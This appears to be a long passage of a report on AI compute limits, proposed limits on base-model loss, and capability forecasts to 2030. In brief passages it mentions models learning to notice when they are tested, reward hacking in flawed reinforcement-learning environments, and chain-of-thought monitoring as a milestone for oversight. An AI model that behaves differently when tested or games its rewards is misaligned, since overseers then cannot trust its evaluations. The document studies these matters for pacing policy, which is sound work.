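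For chips in the same server, Epoch AI put this minimum at 13.7 microseconds per matrix multiplication, including 9.2 microseconds for exchanging results between chips. Each layer takes the equivalent of eight such multiplications per update, or about 110 microseconds. With 60 million tokens per batch and Chinchilla's ratio, a developer could train a model of at most about 700 trillion parameters in nine months. The run would take about 230 million updates of a tenth of a second each, and 6 × 10³¹ FLOP in total. Including delays between servers lowers the limit to about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. The range in the first table is higher because it is based on the assumption that larger models can use larger batches.

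This limit gets stricter as runs grow. Doubling both the network's size and the amount of training text doubles the number of updates and makes the network about 1.26 times as deep, so the minimum training time grows 2.5-fold while compute grows fourfold. By the same scaling, a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would take at least 25 days, including delays between servers, however many chips it used. With 240 training tokens per parameter instead of 20, the minimum would be about two months. Latency should therefore not prevent such a run by 2030.

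The calculation covers only pre-training, and waiting may become a problem sooner in reinforcement learning. A run of 1,000 updates would take nearly four months if each update had to wait almost three hours for new million-token rollouts. Developers can shorten the run by training on slightly outdated rollouts, as Microsoft AI does, but longer thinking still makes reinforcement learning harder to speed up with more chips.

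### One large run or many small sites

Inference avoids most of the limits on a single training run. The 500 gigabytes of parameters in Kimi K2.6 would fit in the memory of two B300 chips, though a provider would use more chips to leave room for users' text. A company can therefore serve a model from many small groups of chips, wherever it can find power. It doesn't need a gigawatt in one place or fast links between sites.

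Delays at the largest sites therefore hold back pre-training much more than inference. Colossus 2 has only about 5% as much computing power as all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. A general shortage of chips or electricity affects both, and a memory shortage particularly affects inference, because agents with long records depend heavily on memory speed.

If chips keep arriving but the largest sites open late, developers will have a reason to use more of their compute for long reasoning and rollouts, which can run at smaller sites. If memory stays scarcer than large sites, they will instead have a reason to favour pre-training and models that need less memory per user.

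## Agreed limits on training

AI companies could also slow down by agreement. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers stop improving their base models once they reach a common limit, until they can monitor the models better. The limit would not restrict reinforcement learning, test-time compute or research. The only published estimate, based on open models, suggests that capability would still grow about half as fast as before.

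### OpenAI's proposal

Pachocki argues that surprising new capabilities come mainly from better prediction of text, so a measure of prediction can warn of them. He thinks developers may not yet be testing for the ones he expects at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70. He also expects today's methods of checking a model's aims to get weaker, and models to get better at noticing when they are being tested or trained. The forum writer Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage of the proposal. Developers would commit not to cross a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or another model reads the written reasoning for signs of misconduct. Later limits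 would follow the same pattern.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. They want safeguards in place before each step up, Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They also disclosed that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

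Most of the agreement's terms are still undecided. Pachocki doesn't set the limit, name the other measurements, choose a milestone or say who would judge whether a company had reached it. The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks. Several OpenAI researchers responded to critics by saying they weren't making a specific proposal. Leicht (2026) had complained a few days earlier, in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, that nobody knew what "pacing" AI development would mean in practice. If OpenAI's loss keeps falling at its 2026 rate, the companies have until about February or March 2027 to settle these terms before a model enters Pachocki's range.

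### Why loss instead of training compute

Regulators have mostly used training compute to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) connects the Act with OpenAI's proposal. A compute limit would not restrict improvements in training methods, so a fixed threshold goes out of date as methods improve. Patel and Han measured training efficiency rising 1.9-fold a year on small models. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP with methods three years newer is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old ones.

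With a limit on loss, better methods let a company reach the limit sooner and more cheaply, but not pass it. Mowshowitz quotes a comment from METR that perplexity is a much better basis for pacing than compute, because efficiency gains seem to make up a large part of the recent acceleration. Loss is also more practical than tests of finished models, since a company can forecast it from smaller runs and plan a large run to stop short of the limit.

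A limit on loss would be harder to enforce than a limit on compute. An inspector can estimate compute from the number of chips and the length of a run, but measuring loss requires access to the model. Inspectors would also have more companies to check over time, because at the same rate of 1.9-fold a year, the compute needed to reach a fixed loss falls to about a seventh in three years.

### Tokenizers and a measure per byte

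Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the average loss per token. A limit of 0.70 per token, not adjusted for this difference, would have stopped Anthropic before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model with a loss of 0.279, while OpenAI could still be training new models.

Dividing the total loss by bytes instead of tokens removes most of this problem. Suppose one model's tokenizer splits a 4,000-byte file into 1,000 tokens and another's splits it into 1,400. If the first model's average loss is 0.70 per token and the second's is 0.50, both have a total loss of 700, or 0.175 per byte. They predict the file equally well, although their per-token losses differ by almost a third.

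Measuring per byte doesn't correct for differences in the text, so a common limit also needs a common test text that no company has trained on. Ivanov met both conditions for open models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a neutral third party could fairly easily assemble such a test for the leading companies (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). Results can therefore be made comparable, provided the companies let someone else run the test.

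### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He welcomes the data and the aim of pacing, but sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

A limit on training compute does not account for the capability that reinforcement learning adds. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) notes that a falling limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked o3, although o3 was the more capable system.

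A company can also make its loss look worse without making its model weaker. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports that changing the training setup or the test format is enough to change the loss. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable.

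A company could make this manipulation harder to spot by training a model to give a probability of one in a billion to only one token in every thousand. Each such token has a loss of 20.7, which would raise an average loss of 0.69 to about 0.71, above a limit of 0.70. A company could also save some of its best text for mid-training, after the official measurement. Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, or by briefly training the model to recover hidden abilities. But some cases would be ambiguous, for example if a company started training its models to predict several tokens at once for ordinary technical reasons. Davidmanheim still considers the loss of a base model harder to manipulate than most alternatives.

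Kaplan's third concern is that companies would respond by scaling up reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be the more dangerous path. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This fits Microsoft AI's experience with reward hacking. Pre-training has no comparable reward for deceiving a grader.

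### Other measures and the law

In addition to loss, Kaplan would track the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies. A capability index would capture the gains from reinforcement learning, but a company learns a model's score only after training it, and the score depends on how many tokens the model may use. If Pachocki is right that models increasingly recognise tests, such scores will also become less reliable. It makes sense to use loss to decide whether to start a run, and the other measures to decide what to do with the finished model.

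凤凰网 adds that Kaplan's measures could work together with a waiting period that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed on 30 November. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and will delay pre-training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei suggests a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

A wait makes each research cycle longer without changing the progress made in each cycle. If a new model arrived every 90 days and research stopped during the wait, a 14-day wait would slow the cycle by 13%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would slow it by 40% to 50%. The real effect would be smaller because researchers would keep using the previous model.

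Amodei's waiting period is one of five proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the others as risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators with access like an employee's, and pacing in general. In the United States, the leading companies have agreed under a White House accord to establish safety standards. Altman cites the accord in support of a discussion about perplexity, but as he describes it, it contains no limit on training. The EU's AI Act is binding, and companies that cross its compute threshold must assess and reduce risks. Neither the accord nor the Act prevents a company from training a base model with a lower loss.

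### What could continue at a fixed loss

Finished systems would keep improving even if base models stopped. To estimate how fast, Ivanov fitted a linear regression to the ECI scores of 19 open models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with the base model's loss and the release date as inputs. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models overall. At that rate, scores would rise by about 28 points over the four years to the end of 2030, instead of 53. For comparison, o3 scored 17 points more than GPT-4o.

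Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies, and it could be wrong in either direction. Developers of open models can train on the outputs of stronger closed models, but this source of progress would disappear if the limit also covered the strongest models. On the other hand, those developers were also putting money and talent into pre-training while their models improved, and a limit would shift those resources to other work.

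Moving chips from pre-training to reinforcement learning would make a limited difference. If each takes half of a company's training compute, moving everything to reinforcement learning doubles the compute for reinforcement learning once. With training compute growing fivefold a year, the company would have reached that level in about five months anyway.

A company could also keep pre-training without breaking the agreement by building smaller models with the same loss. Under the Chinchilla law, a smaller model needs more training compute to reach that loss but less compute for each rollout and answer. Better pre-training methods would also reduce the compute needed to train the smaller model. A limit on loss would thus shift pre-training research towards reducing inference compute, which helps both reinforcement learning and longer thinking.

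How much those two could add depends on the base models that already exist. Neither helps much with problems a model never solves, so the gains should shrink as the remaining problems get harder. Larsen and colleagues still find it plausible that today's base models are good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They think it could then probably build even smarter systems without breaking the limit. That possibility is much of the case for adding other limits. Public evidence can't settle whether it is real, because no leading company has spent years training one base model with all its resources.

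Even an incomplete limit could weaken the flywheel considerably. Suppose the loop gain is 0.9 and blocking better base models reduces it by 48%, to 0.47, in line with Ivanov's estimate. The cycle would then multiply an outside push by 1.9 instead of 10. A self-sustaining cycle with a loop gain of 1.2 would fall to 0.62 and die out. These figures assume that the limit reduces the returns from data, research and revenue equally, which is doubtful. For instance, revenue might suffer less because customers pay for finished systems.

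Research into pre-training would continue too, and its unused results would accumulate. Suppose the limit is a loss of 0.70 and holds for a year, during which methods improve 1.9-fold and the largest possible run grows fourfold, so effective compute rises 7.6-fold. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.5 and the loss above it shrinks with the sixth root of effective compute, the first run after the limit ends would lower the loss from 0.70 to about 0.64. Larsen and colleagues call this build-up an overhang. They think the delay is probably still worthwhile because it gives people time to prepare, but they warn that someone could steal the unused methods or that a company could break the agreement and catch up quickly. They would prefer to limit research on pre-training methods as well.

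*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting research directly. Companies would disclose how they use their chips, an independent auditor would check the figures, and capabilities work could use no more than 15% of compute. In the paper's example, a company starts at 64%. Under the formula Tadepalli uses for software progress, a cut to 15% would slow progress to about 52% of its previous pace if labour stayed the same, or to 23% if the labour consisted of AI agents that lost chips in the same proportion. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that such a cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The cap would also leave an overhang, because a company that abandoned the agreement could move its chips back to research.

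## Capability trends and projections to 2030

AI capability has risen faster since 2024 than before, and the faster pace was continuing in late 2026. Researchers know roughly when progress sped up, but not how much each possible cause contributed, because several of them changed within the same few months. The size of each contribution matters for projections to 2030 because some of these causes can produce only one-time gains. Most forecasts made in the past two years were too low. This is a reason to take the recent trend seriously, but it does not justify confidently extending the trend for four more years.

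### How much progress sped up

In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight curves on four measures of capability. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the data up to a certain point, checked its predictions against later results, then added another data point and repeated the test. Progress had sped up since 2023 on three of the measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models began at a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as the others.

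Several upward-bending curves fit the data almost as well, so the data show an acceleration but don't determine its shape. The choice of curve has little effect on a forecast for the next six months, but it greatly affects one for 2030, because a hyperbola may reach infinity before then while a straight line continues at the same pace.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the time horizon. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan Greenblatt, August 2025) compared the time horizon's doubling times for different periods. The table adds the latest estimate, from METR's update of 20 November 2026, as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

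| Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| Estimate of November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Anthropic's models show a similar change on AECI. According to dprkay, the trend since October 2025 is about 29 points a year. METR estimates that this is 1.9 times the earlier pace, which implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year. A gain of 22 points, the gap between GPT-4o and o3, would have taken about 18 months at the old rate and takes nine at the new one.

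### Why the measurements are getting worse

The November update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. To measure such models, METR added tasks far longer than those in its original set. Most of the human completion times for these tasks are estimates.

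METR had to add new tasks because the best models could already do most of the old ones. If a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, its horizon, the task length at which its fitted success rate is 50%, lies beyond the data. Suppose the ten longest tasks take 16 hours each and the odds of success halve whenever task length doubles. A model's horizon is then about 37 hours if it completes seven of the ten, 64 hours if it completes eight, and 144 hours if it completes nine. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was also uncertain, at about 12 hours with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

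The human times were uncertain in the older set too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that METR typically had about four attempts per task and averaged the times of the successful ones. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no usable measurement and relied on an expert's estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a plausible systematic error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all the horizons equally does not affect how fast they grow.

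The estimated doubling time could still be biased if METR's more skilled testers tended to attempt the harder tasks. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the rest, making the newest models' horizons too low and the true growth faster than estimated. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

The same multiple of task length can also represent different gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian used AI systems' results to estimate how difficult each task was for them, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This could have made progress after GPT-4, whose horizon was 4 minutes, look faster than it was. It cannot explain the fast growth in 2026, because Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached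 about five hours by the start of that year.

A larger problem is that most of the tasks have answers a program can check. METR's update includes some that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. The researchers considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They did make some progress on evaluation design. Faisal writes that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar". But there are too few tasks that require judgment to calculate a trend.

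Data from everyday work suggest that models handle much shorter tasks than their ECI scores imply. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use by their own staff. At an 80% success rate, models could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons inferred from the same models' ECI scores were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long.

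If the gap stayed at 33-fold and the horizon doubled every four months, the horizon on real work would trail the benchmark horizon by about 20 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied. Slower growth would be a more serious problem for forecasts than a fixed delay. The comparison is weakened because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from another index and because some of the tasks that staff assign may be impossible. If 15% are impossible, a model must complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, and if more than 20% are impossible, no model can reach 80%.

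The ECI has a similar limitation. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two are roughly level on the ECI.

### What each explanation predicts

If reinforcement learning for reasoning caused the acceleration, each company's scores should have begun rising faster when it adopted the method, mainly in subjects with checkable answers. OpenAI's scores sped up in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, which is consistent with adoption at different times. The three measures that accelerated in Epoch AI's comparison also mostly cover programming and mathematics. However, the best-fitting trend line with one break for METR's data has the break around April 2024, five months before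 o1. Several models without long reasoning already fit the faster trend. Companies may have been using reinforcement learning on programming tasks before they released models that reason at length.

This explanation also predicts that capability growth will slow once reinforcement learning uses about as much compute as pre-training, because its compute can then no longer grow faster than the total compute budget. METR's latest doubling time shows no slowdown. Either reinforcement learning has not yet reached that limit, or it has become more efficient, or another factor is now driving the growth.

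If larger budgets per task contributed to the acceleration, it should shrink when every model gets the same number of tokens. The closest test is WeirdML V2, which limits models to five attempts and showed no acceleration. A larger budget can have a substantial effect. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, it produced a rise from 2 hours to 14 hours, which equals about 11 months of progress at a doubling time of four months. But older models could not use such budgets, so larger budgets explain part of the acceleration only in combination with better training.

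If pre-training had caused the acceleration in scores, base models' loss should have fallen faster at the same time, and the gains should extend to subjects that reinforcement learning did not target. The loss of OpenAI's base models hardly changed while its scores accelerated in 2024 and 2025, which rules out pre-training as the main cause in those years. Pre-training is a more plausible cause in 2026, when the loss fell steeply, although the ECI shows no matching break in trend. At Anthropic, the jump that dprkay sees with Mythos may reflect a larger base model, since Mythos models are larger than Opus models. If so, no similar jump would happen until the next increase in model size.

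Benchmark selection would make scores rise faster on the kinds of tasks companies train for than on unfamiliar tasks and ordinary work. Naam's figures, Hong's tests and METR's judgment tasks all fit this prediction. But selection cannot explain recent results in mathematics. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. Companies could not have trained their models on the answers, because nobody knew them. Selection therefore probably makes progress look broader than it is, but the progress in mathematics is real.

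The remaining possible explanation is AI-assisted research, which should keep progress accelerating even if compute grows no faster than before. It came too late to explain the change in 2024, and the case for it in 2026 rests mainly on METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic.

No single cause fits all the dates. The most plausible account is that reasoning training and larger budgets drove the acceleration in 2024 and 2025, and that larger base models and AI-assisted research contributed more in 2026. If so, the steady trend on METR's chart combines several short-term boosts and will continue only if more of them follow.

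### Four more years of compute

Compute is easier to project than capability. The table projects compute growth from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030 at three annual rates: 2.5-fold, the recent growth in the computing power of AI chips sold; 3.3-fold, the growth of the largest data centre; and fourfold, the growth of the largest known training runs. The last two columns also assume that efficiency improves each year, either 1.9-fold, the gain Patel and Han measured in small models, or threefold, a higher case in which AI speeds up research.

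| Growth in compute per year | Compute after four years | With 1.9-fold efficiency gains a year | With threefold efficiency gains a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 39× | 510× | 3,200× |
| 3.3-fold | 119× | 1,500× | 9,600× |
| 4-fold | 256× | 3,300× | 21,000× |

By the end of 2030, growth in physical compute alone would allow roughly one more hundredfold increase like those between earlier numbered GPT models. The most generous combination of assumptions would allow about two such increases in effective compute. Over four years, switching between the two efficiency assumptions changes the result by a factor of six, about as much as switching between the slowest and fastest growth in compute.

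None of these multiples converts directly into capability. Companies divide their compute among pre-training, reinforcement learning, experiments and serving customers, and the returns differ. Suppose all the gains went to pre-training, the loss above the floor were inversely proportional to the sixth root of effective compute, and the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.5. A 256-fold increase in effective compute would then lower the loss from 0.73 to about 0.59, and a 21,000-fold increase would lower it to 0.54. Nobody can say what a model with either loss could do.

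*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the more basic objection that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, whereas one degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the scale. A small rise in a benchmark score can be a large advance, or the reverse. A statement such as "100 times the compute makes a model twice as capable" therefore has no clear meaning unless it specifies the tasks.

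The relation between compute and any one measure can also change, and the time horizon is an example. The next table starts from a time horizon of 40 hours at the end of 2026 and projects it four years ahead under three different doubling times, counting 2,000 hours as a working year.

| Doubling time | Growth by the end of 2030 | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 116-fold | 2.3 working years |
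| 4 months | 4,100-fold | 82 working years |
| 3.6 months | 10,300-fold | 206 working years |

Training compute for the largest models grew about four- to fivefold a year both when the horizon was doubling every seven months and after that doubling sped up, so a forecast of compute growth is compatible with any row of the table. The longer horizons are impossible to measure directly because no person can spend 82 years on a test task. Researchers would have to use the output of whole teams or estimate the times.

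### The main forecasts

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) extrapolates trends in investment, compute, power and benchmark scores. It concludes that this growth can probably continue to 2030, and predicts that by then AI will write complex scientific software from a description, help mathematicians formalise sketched proofs and answer open-ended questions about laboratory procedures in biology. By October 2026, AI had already gone well beyond the forecast for mathematics. The forecast depends on AI revenue growing enough to sustain investment, or on investors expecting that revenue to arrive later, but it does not depend on AI speeding up AI research.

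Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, by 2030. Todd expected pre-training, reinforcement learning, test-time compute and agent scaffolding (the software that lets a model act on its own) to keep improving models through 2028, and all four have done so to date. The case relies mostly on better base models and better reasoning continuing to strengthen each other, while outside funding pays for the compute. Research automation would bring AGI sooner but is not essential.

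The time horizon is essential to the AI Futures model, from the group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. The model estimates how much effective compute AI needs to reach milestones in automating research, and how much reaching each milestone speeds up progress toward the rest. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines one milestone, the "automated coder", as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in that update, partly because the time horizon was growing faster and partly because he lowered the 80% horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one.

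Todd's forecast of about six hours for the 80% horizon at the end of 2026 seems on track. Growing from there to one working year (2,000 hours) takes 8.4 doublings, which would last until autumn 2029 at a steady four months each. Reaching one working year by mid-2028 requires the doubling time to keep shrinking.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledge that people disagree strongly about whether it will. They also acknowledge that it is unclear what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They therefore added two other ways to set the requirement, one based on revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They prefer the uplift method. Because an uplift of 1 means no help, they estimate how fast uplift minus 1 doubles.

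METR's survey of AI's effect on the value of people's work shows how heavily this kind of extrapolation can depend on two early, subjective answers. Participants estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The excess over 1 grew from 0.3 to 1.0, doubling about every seven months. If that continued, the multiplier would be 4.3 in March 2027 and 12 a year later, but participants forecast only 2.5 for March 2027. A small error in the first answer has a large effect. If the true multiplier in March 2025 was 1.5, the extrapolation for March 2027 falls from 4.3 to 3.

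Lifland and colleagues revised their forecast again after METR's November report on Anthropic. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the report, the most bullish member of the group gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

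The new forecast relies almost entirely on the research path and on METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that the resulting 1.7-fold speed-up is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. But measured capabilities are behind that scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found quantitative progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, which Lifland and Kokotajlo revised to about 75% in July. Either AI speeds up research at a lower level of capability than they expected, or METR's estimate of AI's contribution is too high. If AI's share were 44%, as the calculation based on research compute suggested, the speed-up would be 1.4-fold.

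Nesov's forecast depends on revenue failing to keep up. Even if growth in training compute falls from 3.55-fold to about 1.4-fold a year after 2028, compute would be about 25 times its end-2026 level by the end of 2030, not far below the 39-fold increase in the table's slowest case. The slowdown would have a much larger effect in the 2030s than before 2030. If automated research keeps accelerating without more compute, as the AI Futures group expects, the slowdown could come too late to matter.

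In late 2026, two of DeepMind's founders also gave early dates for AGI. The Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis expected it within two to three years, and Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In October 2026 Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. The forecasts came from AI experts, company leaders, the public and superforecasters, who are people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments that company leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

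| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
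| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | about $65 billion |

Todd was more optimistic than most about both FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro. The forecasts for mathematics were the furthest off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an unsolved problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. Todd gave this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, partly because solving hard problems with known answers seemed quite different from having new ideas.

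Some forecasts erred in the other direction. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for frontier AI revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. Greenblatt had thought there were reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, such as an eight-hour time horizon by August, but found that progress had been only somewhat faster than the historical rate. Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

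Todd identifies two mistakes behind the low forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so Todd often forecast a number halfway between the old and new trends. Todd also read benchmark scores as if every percentage point were equal. If a model starts with a score of 2% and its odds of success double at regular intervals, its scores will be 2%, 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%, 72%, 84% and 91%. The first three doublings add only 12 points, and the next three add 43. Someone who extends the early gains in a straight line will forecast scores that are far too low, even if the underlying progress never speeds up.

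Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Forecasters underestimated progress on two other benchmarks. They expected 60% on OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks, and 62% on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, but the results were 72.6% and 82%. Todd's forecast of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026 was lower than the 40% this group expected for the end of 2025, so a better forecast was possible with the information available.

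Cotra's forecast shows how giving a wide range can help. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 24-hour time horizon for the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By November, METR's estimate was about a working week, near the top of that range, though it was based on a different set of tasks.

These results favour extending the recent trend for about a year over assuming a return to an older, slower one. They give much weaker support for longer extrapolations. Most of the misses came from underestimating the faster pace after 2024, so they are closer to one surprise than to many independent tests. Extrapolating the earlier trend would have missed the faster pace too. A forecast that extended the seven-month doubling time from early 2024 would have been about 12 times too low by November 2026 if the horizon had instead doubled every four months. Similarly, if the seven-month trend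 returns in early 2028, a forecast based on today's four-month trend would be about 12 times too high by late 2030.
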